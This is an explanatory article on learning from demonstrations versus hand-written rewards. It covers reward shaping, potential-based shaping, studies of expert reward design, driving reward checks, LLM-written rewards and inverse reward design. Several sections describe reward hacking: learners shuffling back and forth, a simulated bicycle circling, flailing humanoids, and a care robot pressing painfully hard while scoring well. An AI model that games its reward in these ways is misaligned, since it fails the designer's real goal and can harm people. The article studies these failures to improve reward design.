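# Learning from demonstrations instead of hand-written rewards

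## Three ways to tell a learner what to do

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, trains a machine to act by giving it recordings of someone doing the task. Its main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the machine makes its own attempts, receives a reward (a number for how well they went), and adjusts its behaviour to raise it. Engineers use both for systems in which each action changes the situation the next action has to deal with, such as robots, game players, self-driving cars, and language models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The usual motive for imitation, given by Foster, Block and Misra (2024) in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, is that in many domains, such as robotic grasping, people find it simple to show the behaviour they want but hard to design a reward that produces it.

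Suppose a robot arm is holding a peg and has a few seconds to get it to the bottom of a hole in a socket on the table. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* that for some related tasks, such as pushing a wire into a connector, it is difficult to imagine any fixed motion that would cope with variation in the wire's shape and stiffness. The arm therefore has to learn a rule for reacting to its sensor readings, and somebody has to supply a signal it can learn from.

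### A score, a recording or a judgement

A designer can write a score. Vecerik and colleagues wrote two for their simulated insertion tasks. The simpler one pays 10 points when the tip of the plug comes within a small tolerance of its goal at the bottom of the socket, and the attempt then ends. For a plug with a single tip, and leaving out the weights on each direction, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } \lVert g - x \rVert < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

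where $x$ is the position of the tip, $g$ the goal and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. Their other score measures distance at every moment, first from the plug to the socket's opening and then from the opening to the bottom, so that it rises all the way through a correct insertion. (Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is reward shaping.) Designers can also mix the two: *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a term for the peg's distance and orientation at every step with a bonus for alignment or insertion.

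Any such formula needs measurements as input. If the gripper holds the peg rigidly, the robot can calculate the peg's position from its own joint angles. If only a camera can show whether the job is done, someone first has to build a program that recognises success in an image. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robot arms, provides a classifier for this. The classifier uses the observation to estimate the probability that the task is complete, and the logarithm of that probability serves as the reward.

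An operator can instead do the task through the robot. In experiments by Vecerik and colleagues, a person held one robot arm by the wrist and guided it through the insertion while a second arm, real or simulated, copied the movement, so the person's hand did not disturb the arm doing the task. Collecting 100 demonstrations per task, each about 25 steps or five seconds long, took 10 to 15 minutes of interaction with the robot. Luo and colleagues had the operator steer the robot with a Space Mouse, a hand controller for movement in three dimensions. Both methods record an observation and an action for every step, but they can only record what the operator manages to do. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, give the example of turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions, which is trivial for a robot but difficult to demonstrate on most control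 interfaces.

The third way is to let the arm try the task and have a person judge its attempts. In *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (2020), the person watches two short video clips and picks the better one, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare. In other methods, the person gives a running numerical score. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) also lists rankings and spoken or physical corrections as feedback that robots have learned from. The judgement can also be implicit. In the peg-insertion experiments of *RLIF* (2023), the operator takes over whenever the arm appears to be doing badly, and the software gives the step just before the takeover a negative reward.

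### States, actions and returns

The same terms describe all of these signals. The state is everything about the arm, the peg and the hole that affects what happens next. The learner gets only an observation, the part of the state that its sensors capture. In Luo and colleagues' work, this is camera images and the gripper's pose (its position and orientation), its velocity, and the forces and torques on it. An action is what the learner does at one step, here a small change of pose in six dimensions, three for position and three for rotation. The learner issues ten actions a second, and a conventional controller running a hundred times faster carries them out.

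The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule the learner uses to pick its next action from what it observes. In current systems it is typically a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the horizon, $H$, is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Peg insertion in *RLIF* runs at ten steps a second for at most 50 steps, so $H$ is 50 and an episode lasts at most five seconds.

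If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return from that step onward is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-t} r_H = \sum_{k=0}^{H-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. With the 10-point score and $\gamma = 0.99$, an insertion at step 25 is worth $10 \times 0.99^{24}$, about 7.9, seen from the first step, and an insertion at step 50 is worth about 6.1. The score contains no term for speed, so the difference comes entirely from the discount.

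Scores can also be penalties. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) gives a real robot arm 0 for every step with the peg in the hole, −0.5 for every step with the peg held above it, and −1 for every other step, over episodes of 100 steps. Without discounting, an attempt that never gets the peg above or into the hole totals −100, while one that spends 20 steps on the approach, 10 above the hole and 70 inside it totals −25.

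### The reward and the task metric

Training increases the return, but the designer wants pegs in holes, which the task metric measures. In *RLIF*, this metric is the share of 20 trials in which the peg ends up in its matching hole within a certain tolerance. The 10-point score is nearly the same as this metric, but the distance score can rise while the success rate stays the same.

Careful reward designers keep the training reward separate from the metric used to judge the result. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an automated agent writes rewards for control tasks. Its instructions include a separate acceptance metric for judging the trained policy and a warning that a rise in the designed reward "is not by itself task progress". In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), the metric is the number of time steps on which a simulated creature is not hungry, while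 the rewards available for training are weighted sums of several variables.

The three methods also differ in how often they give feedback. The 10-point score is a sparse reward. A successful 25-step episode gives no reward on 24 of its steps, and a failed episode gives none at all. A distance score is a dense signal, which means it gives feedback at every step or nearly every step. Demonstrations are also dense, because they include the operator's action at each step, and they don't need to contain any reward. A comparison between two clips gives one answer for all the steps in both.

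### From the signal to a policy

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy usually starts out unable to do the task, and the algorithm adds some randomness to its actions so that the arm tries different things. After each attempt, the algorithm compares the return with its estimate, then makes the actions that led to a better return more likely and the others less likely. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, each update takes a small step in the direction that increases $J$ fastest, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The algorithm receives only the results of the actions the arm tried, never the correct action. Under the 10-point score, every attempt scores zero until one reaches the bottom of the hole.

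Imitation starts from the right action, or at least the teacher's. The simplest method is behaviour cloning: supervised training of a policy to predict the teacher's action from the observation, much as one would train an image classifier on labelled photographs. Given $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, Foster and colleagues write the most basic version as a search for the policy with the fewest mismatches,

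$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(x_h^i) \neq a_h^i\}$$

where $x_h^i$ is what the teacher faced at step $h$ of demonstration $i$, $a_h^i$ is what the teacher did, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. A robot's joint velocities will almost never match exactly, so for continuous actions the trainer minimises something like the squared difference instead. The formula contains no reward, and the arm can stand idle while the computer fits the policy. Trouble can start when the arm moves again, since small early mistakes may carry it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes more of them (compounding error).

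Judgements usually train the learner indirectly. In preference learning, a model learns to score attempts as a person would, based on that person's choices between them, and reinforcement learning then uses these scores as its reward.

Methods also differ in whose behaviour they learn from. On-policy training uses data from the learner's own current attempts, while off-policy training uses data from another source, such as a human operator, another program or an older version of the learner. Classical policy-gradient methods are on-policy because they estimate how good the current policy is by averaging the returns of its own episodes, and an operator's returns would show how well the operator performs instead.

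Vecerik and colleagues chose an off-policy algorithm so that demonstrations could go into the same pool as the robot's own experience. The algorithm estimates an action value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It does so by pulling the estimate towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $s'$ is the state that came next. It makes no difference to this relation who chose $a$. A step in which a person lowered the peg into the hole is as usable as one that the arm stumbled on, provided the record includes the reward, and the algorithm can store both and return to them many times. Luo and colleagues fix the mixture: half of every training batch comes from earlier data such as demonstrations, and half from the arm's own attempts.

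Imitation has the same division. With logged data, the learner gets only a fixed set of the teacher's own episodes. In the interactive version that Foster and colleagues describe, the learner acts, and the teacher labels each state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The learner's own behaviour therefore determines which states get labelled.

### What each signal costs

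People often praise a training method as "sample-efficient", but the term doesn't specify what counts as a sample. A method mostly needs demonstrations, environment steps, human judgements and engineering hours, and a unit of one can be much harder to obtain than a unit of another.

A demonstration is one recorded episode. Luo and colleagues started each task with 20 demonstrations. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 10 for picking up a block, 10 for opening a drawer, and 50 for inserting an object into a rotating socket. These counts don't include the cost of a skilled operator and equipment.

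An environment step is one action carried out and one new observation. A step takes a little computing time in a simulator and a fraction of a second on a real arm, where a million steps at ten a second take nearly 28 hours of continuous motion. Resets, which return the arm and the objects to a starting position between episodes, add to that time. A person can do them by hand, or the robot can learn a second policy that undoes the work of the first, as in one of the tasks of Luo and colleagues. The second policy takes environment steps of its own.

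A human judgement is an answer to a single question, such as which of two clips is better. Each answer is quick to give, so the limit is how many a person has the patience for. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) treats thousands of answers as too many to reasonably ask of a person, and about a hundred as manageable.

Engineering hours are the hardest to count, and papers seldom report them. They go into writing the reward, building the success detector, and debugging both. *What, not how* (2020) describes a workable shaped reward for a difficult insertion task as hard to design and slow to test. All eight research teams that explained their driving rewards for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) described some form of trial and error, in which they changed the weights or terms by hand until the learned driving was satisfactory. Every such change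 also uses up environment steps, because testing a reward means training a policy on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates this with one round of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the rewards. The model proposes eight rewards for a button-pressing task, and each requires its own training run of a million steps.

A method can use little of one of these units and a lot of another because each signal requires human effort at a different stage. A written score takes engineering hours up front. A computer can then apply it to any number of attempts with almost no further effort, but learning from it takes many environment steps. With demonstrations, a person works through every episode in the training set, but cloning them requires no trial runs. Each judgement takes less human effort than a demonstration, but the robot must first produce attempts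 to judge, so this method also uses environment steps.

The resources each method needs also depend on the setting. In a simulator, the eight million steps of that single Eureka round require only computation. One real arm taking ten steps a second without a pause would need more than nine days to complete them.

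## Writing a reward by hand, and how it goes wrong

A designer can make the reward equal to the task metric, which the 10-point insertion score nearly matches, but such a reward is usually sparse and hard to learn from. She can also reward progress along the way, as the distance score does. This speeds up learning, but the behaviour that gets the most reward may no longer be the one she intended.

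In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto favor using the task metric as the reward, so that the designer specifies what to achieve, not how. Few people follow this advice. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to one of the textbook's rewards. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which usually means adjusting the reward until the learner both trains quickly and does well on the task metric.

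### Paid for every step closer

Suppose a learner stands five steps from a goal. Reaching the goal is worth 10 and ends the episode. To speed things up, the designer adds 1 for every step that brings the learner closer and gives nothing for a step away. A learner that walks straight to the goal collects five payments of 1, with the 10 arriving on the last step, so its return is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4 + 10\gamma^4$$

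With a discount factor of 0.99 this comes to about 14.5. But the learner can also step forward, step back, and step forward again for as long as it likes. It then collects 1 on every other step, for a return of

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

which is about 50.3. The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal, and a better learning algorithm will only find that out sooner. This is reward hacking: scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* objects that the term unfairly blames the learner, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

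With a discount factor of 0.95, walking to the goal earns a return of 12.7, and shuffling on the spot earns 10.3. Above about 0.96, shuffling earns more. A designer could therefore test her reward at 0.95, see the learner walk to the goal, then raise the discount factor for an unrelated reason and get a learner that shuffles on the spot, even though she never changed the reward.

A time limit doesn't fix this either. In a 50-step episode with no discounting, shuffling to the end earns 25 points and walking straight to the goal earns 15. The highest-scoring plan is to shuffle for 44 steps and then walk to the goal, arriving on step 49 with 37 points. A task metric that only counts arrivals would record this as a success.

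Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but at first did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

The obvious repair is to charge 1 for each step away, so that going forward and back roughly cancels out. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general version of this in 1999. The designer first writes a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state looks. Whenever the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, she then adds to the ordinary reward a bonus of

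$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The learner gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves. To see what this does over a whole episode, write out the discounted bonuses for a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the learner enters it and a minus sign when the learner leaves it, both times with the same power of $\gamma$. These terms cancel, leaving only the two ends of the path, so what the learner did in between doesn't affect the total.

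In the five-step example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step towards the goal earns a bonus of $0.99 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.04$, and the step back loses 0.95. A learner that walks straight to the goal collects discounted bonuses totalling $0 - (-5) = 5$. A learner that shuffles back and forth forever also collects 5, because the potential it ends on after $n$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The 10 points for arriving are worth about 9.6 from the start, so walking to the goal is worth about 14.6 in total, compared with 5 for shuffling.

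Since every policy gets the same total bonus from a given starting state, the bonus can't change which policy is best, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. Otherwise the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ remains in the total and rewards the learner for ending the episode in one place instead of another. The bonus still helps because it gives the learner useful feedback from the first step. Under the plain reward, that step gets 0 in either direction. With the bonus, a step towards the goal gets 1.04 and a step away gets −0.94. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for methods that learn action values, adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the learner's estimates at the potential instead of at zero, so the potential serves as a first guess that experience can correct.

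She still has to guess the potential. The ideal one is the return that the best policy would get from each state, because a learner could then step to whichever neighbouring state looks best, but writing it down would require having already solved the task. A crude guess can mislead the learner. If the potential for peg insertion is the straight-line distance to the bottom of the hole, a peg pressed against the outside of the socket scores as almost inserted. Vecerik and colleagues avoided this in their distance score by measuring first to the opening and then to the bottom. A poor potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much harder to find.

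The guarantee also depends on the ordinary reward being right, because potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in it. Many designers never write down an ordinary reward on its own, but use a single formula that mixes it with the bonuses.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues studied what happens when people write reward formulas by trial and error. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world in which the correct task metric is known, so they could check every reward against it. An agent lives on a grid of 4×4 or 6×6 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. It is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which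 the agent is not hungry.

A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The researchers built candidate rewards from values between −1 and 1 and threw out those that would obviously teach the agent to stay at the water and drink, which left 5,196. They trained an agent on each reward ten times, for 2,000 episodes, and ranked the rewards by how many steps without hunger the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and repeated the experiment.

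The two rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates (the size of each update). With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 at 0.99, over 1,000 training runs each. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. When the researchers compared four algorithms in pairs on 107 expert-written rewards, the highest tau was 0.25, and the other five pairs lay between −0.08 and 0.13.

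These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. The totals cover the whole of training, so a reward can rank lower because the agent learned slowly under it, even if the agent ended up behaving well. With only ten runs per reward, chance also changes the order of rewards that are about equally good. But the largest differences held up over 1,000 runs when the setting changed and 30 when the algorithm changed, so noise can't explain them. A researcher who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another has therefore given the first one an advantage.

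The same team then watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The team called all the participants experts, although most were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win $10 if the resulting agent finished in the top ten. 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, even though any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric directly.

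For each submitted reward, the researchers computed the best policy and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as a policy computed from the metric itself. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 53% did not encode the task, so more training would not have helped.

Many participants had also overfitted, tuning the reward to the particular algorithm and settings they were using. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger under one of these algorithms and submitted one that gave about 1,000. However, the threshold for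 "clearly better" was fairly low, at a difference of 20,000 steps over a training run of a million.

The researchers had asked participants to think aloud, and the transcripts suggest where the invalid rewards came from. Most participants (83%) scored each of the four situations by how good it was to be in. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. The resulting reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. This ranks the situations sensibly, but the learner maximises the sum of rewards over the episode, and it does that by standing at the water and drinking indefinitely.

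Rough arithmetic shows why the agent stays at the water and goes hungry for the entire episode. It collects 0.3 there on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, as it can be on the smaller grid, and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps on average before thirst returns. Each of those steps earns 0.7 more than staying at the water, for a total gain of about 7. But the agent then walks back hungry and thirsty, getting −1 per step instead of 0.3, and loses about 12, so the trip lowers its total reward.

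Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. It worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

### Eight checks before training

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines rewards for a more realistic task than the toy problem Hungry Thirsty, written by researchers who were not limited to an hour. The rewards come from 19 published studies, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. The review proposes eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward on paper. In the journal version, a reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

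| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, not an outcome | A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from the way people would | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | Driving scores higher than parking even with a crash every hundred metres or so |
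| Learnable loophole | Trained policies share a bad habit that the reward encourages | A racing car clings to the centre of the track and misses the best line |
| Missing attribute | The formula leaves out something that matters | With no term for comfort, the car accelerates and brakes harshly |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
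| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward to make one algorithm perform better | The final training run is longer than any of the runs used for tuning |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | Of ten papers examined closely, one described them all thoroughly |

The check on preference order needs only two imagined drives and some addition. One drive goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, the car stays where it was parked. Presumably everyone would rather have the parked car. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is

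$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - 0.00002\,\Delta c$$

where $\Delta d$ is progress along the route in metres, $\Delta v$ the change in speed in km/h, and $\Delta c$ the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$ measure how much more of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h, having swerved completely into the other lane, gets 500 for progress, 3 for speed, −2 for the lane and −0.00002 for being wrecked. That makes 501. The parked car gets 0. With this scaling, a total wreck costs as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

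The CARLA reward gives a completed drive 1,003, more than it gives for crashing or staying put, so a policy that can reach the destination earns the most by doing so. But a policy that can't yet drive safely earns more by setting off and crashing than by staying put, which is the wrong ordering. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares these two outcomes under the nine published rewards for which enough information was available, and seven of them rank the crash higher.

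The check on risk tolerance catches rewards that get this order right. Add a third drive, which reaches its destination safely, and ask how often a car would have to succeed before driving and parking came out equal. If $p$ is the share of successful drives, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the return of that drive, without discounting. A 2018 study of crossing intersections with a blocked view, by David Isele and colleagues, used a reward of −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Crashing halfway then comes to about −10.1, waiting out the 20-second limit to −1, and crossing safely to 0.8. Solving the equation gives $p = 0.83$, or about five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so any policy that drives more than about 110 metres per collision scores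 higher than one that stays put.

The strictest of the nine rewards broke even at about one kilometre per collision, which is around 2,000 times the crash rate in the review's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Low collision penalties have a reasonable defence. A beginner crashes constantly, so if the penalty is high enough, the learner will find that not driving earns more reward, and then never get any practice. The review accepts this but argues that the designer should keep the true penalty in the task and deal with the learning problem separately. She can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

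Thirteen of the 19 studies clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for overtaking, keeping its distance from other vehicles or steering straight. Eight of those thirteen were among the ten papers that the review examined most closely, and none of the eight said which part of the formula was the real objective and which was shaping, or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. The teams' habit of adjusting their formulas by trial and error may be why the review found no spectacular failures like the circling bicycle. A designer who watches the trained policy will notice a car going round in circles and change the weights. She is much less likely to notice that the penalty for crashing is so small that a crash every hundred metres would be acceptable under the formula, since this flaw may never show in a policy that has learned to drive reasonably well.

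According to the review, a designer can reasonably use trial and error to tune a shaping bonus that she keeps separate from the true reward, or to correct the true reward when the learner's behaviour has shown her something about what she wants. But she shouldn't change the definition of the task because it is difficult for an algorithm to learn.

Even a reward based only on outcomes can be wrong. One example is scoring a taxi service by the average share of the route it completes. A service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway would score 50%. So would a service that takes them all the way on half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but most people would much rather use the second service.

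### Can a language model write it?

Much of the work described so far consists of writing a short program, running it, looking at the numbers, and revising, which language models now do well. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2024, automates this cycle. A language model receives the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python. The software trains a separate policy on each, scores the policies on the task metric, and keeps the reward function whose policy did best. It then sends that function back to the language model with a summary of how the value of each term changed during training, and the model uses this to write the next batch.

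*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) reports a button-pressing round in which one model wrote eight plausible rewards. All eight ran without errors, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A difference this large is a good argument for trying many rewards. The paper also describes rewards from this family of methods as typically far better than human-written ones.

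But Eureka needs the task metric to choose among candidate rewards. It automates the search for a dense reward that the learner can use, and the designer still has to define success. Whether the final behaviour is right depends on how well her definition captures what she wanted.

The same paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that tests methods of this kind under equal conditions. Its main comparison covers six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines their members, did best overall but fell behind another method on the humanoid robot tasks. The other methods had no consistent ranking.

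The researchers also took 30 design choices from the literature and their own ideas and switched them on one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the saved version of the policy that scored highest under that reward, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- ranking the rewards by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

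Other plausible choices, such as giving the model tips on reward writing or including the environment's source code in its prompt, had no clear effect. The tests covered nine tasks with five runs per condition, so they could easily have missed small benefits. The researchers also did not vary the language model.

Each task in BIRD comes with a reference reward that its creators wrote by hand, which the software hides from the language model. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the researchers tracked how far the generated rewards were from this reference for each of four methods, using a measure that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the distance shrank significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and grew in ten. The policies still improved, even though the generated rewards did not converge on the hand-written ones. The later rounds mostly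 seemed to adjust weights.

#### High scores for strange walking

Two of the researchers then watched videos of trained policies and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Of the 67 policies learned for the humanoid robot's two tasks, walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The robots flailed frantically, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

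Reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, so this could have been a quirk of the training. To rule that out, the researchers wrote two clearly wrong policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the best learned policies, so the fault lay in the reference reward, which people had written. It combines terms for posture, forward speed and low effort, which together were meant to describe walking, but other movements evidently score well on it too.

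In a simulated care task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored high on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, both authors of the paper who knew what the study was for, although they could not see which method had produced a clip. On clips they both rated, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83, but their naturalness ratings at only 0.54. A larger and more independent group might well judge many of the robot-arm clips differently. There is much less doubt about the humanoid, because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. The judgment of the scripted policies doesn't depend much on the raters, since nobody would describe hopping backwards as walking.

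An alternative is to replace the score with a judge that watches the robot. Some methods already use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to rate frames from each attempt. This works best where failure is visible. Human ratings of completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, where anyone can see whether a drawer is open, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends partly on contact forces that cameras don't show. The vision-language model matched the benchmark score about as well as people did on poor policies, but on the best ones its average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that relies on such a judge would therefore have the least guidance when choosing between good and very good policies.

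*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses video for a different purpose, to tell the language model what went wrong. In the paper's example, a four-legged robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs. It would score well for forward motion, and training statistics alone might not reveal the problem. The software therefore stores each reward with a video-based description of the behaviour it produced, and the language model can return to any earlier attempt and revise it. On seven simulated tasks, a video model rated how well the behaviour matched the request at an average of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for earlier methods. People also preferred the new behaviour, but only in 51 to 63% of the pairs they compared, which suggests the improvement is smaller than the ratings imply.

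Language models have made the trial and error of reward design much easier, and they write better dense rewards than most people do. But the designer still has to define success. If a robot can satisfy her definition by hopping backwards, a more powerful search will probably find that policy more often.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods take some formula at face value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that the robot treat its designer's formula as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

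In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot comes across lava. She never thought about lava, so her formula has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight through. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on all of her test maps, so her choice of formula is not evidence of what she thinks of lava.

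To make this precise, the researchers describe each path the robot could take by a list of features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $w$ be the weights that capture what the designer really wants, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the robot's paths when it follows $\tilde w$ on the training maps. The key assumption is that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

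$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is how good the resulting behaviour is by her true standards, and $\beta$ says how reliable she is as a designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the reward she wrote:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

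$P(w)$ is the probability the robot gave that goal beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. This sum corrects for goals under which almost any formula would have looked good.

On maps without lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the calculation, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start. Suppose the robot thinks the reward for crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be 0 or −10. A shortcut across one such square saves three steps, each with a reward of −1, so the robot gains 3 by taking it if lava is harmless and loses 7 if it isn't. A planner that avoids risk takes the long way round, though it could also stop and ask.

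The same reasoning protects against some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors always agreed about where the target was on the training maps, and the designer's formula happened to use only one of them. On the new map, the sensors disagreed in some places. A robot that followed the formula literally went wherever that one sensor indicated a target, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors indicated.

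Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is impractical because it requires working out the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer could have written. One approximation uses a random sample of rewards. Another computes the robot's behaviour under the written reward on the training maps, treats that behaviour as the designer's demonstrations, and applies a standard method for inferring a reward from them. The parameter $\beta$ acts as the number of demonstrations, so the more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the more demonstrations the behaviour counts as. On this view, a written reward is mostly an indirect way of showing good behaviour on the training maps.

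The experiments took place in small grid worlds and were not designed to measure the drawbacks of caution. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar may get very little done in a place where most things are unfamiliar. The results from Hungry Thirsty do support the basic idea, since many of the participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones, much as one would expect if they had pictured the easy ones while writing. But the method can't help when the reward already fails in the situations the designer had in mind. For example, given the reward for stepping closer to a goal and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that trusted its designer would work out that the reward leads to shuffling back and forth, and infer that she wanted this.

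## What one episode teaches: a demonstration against a score

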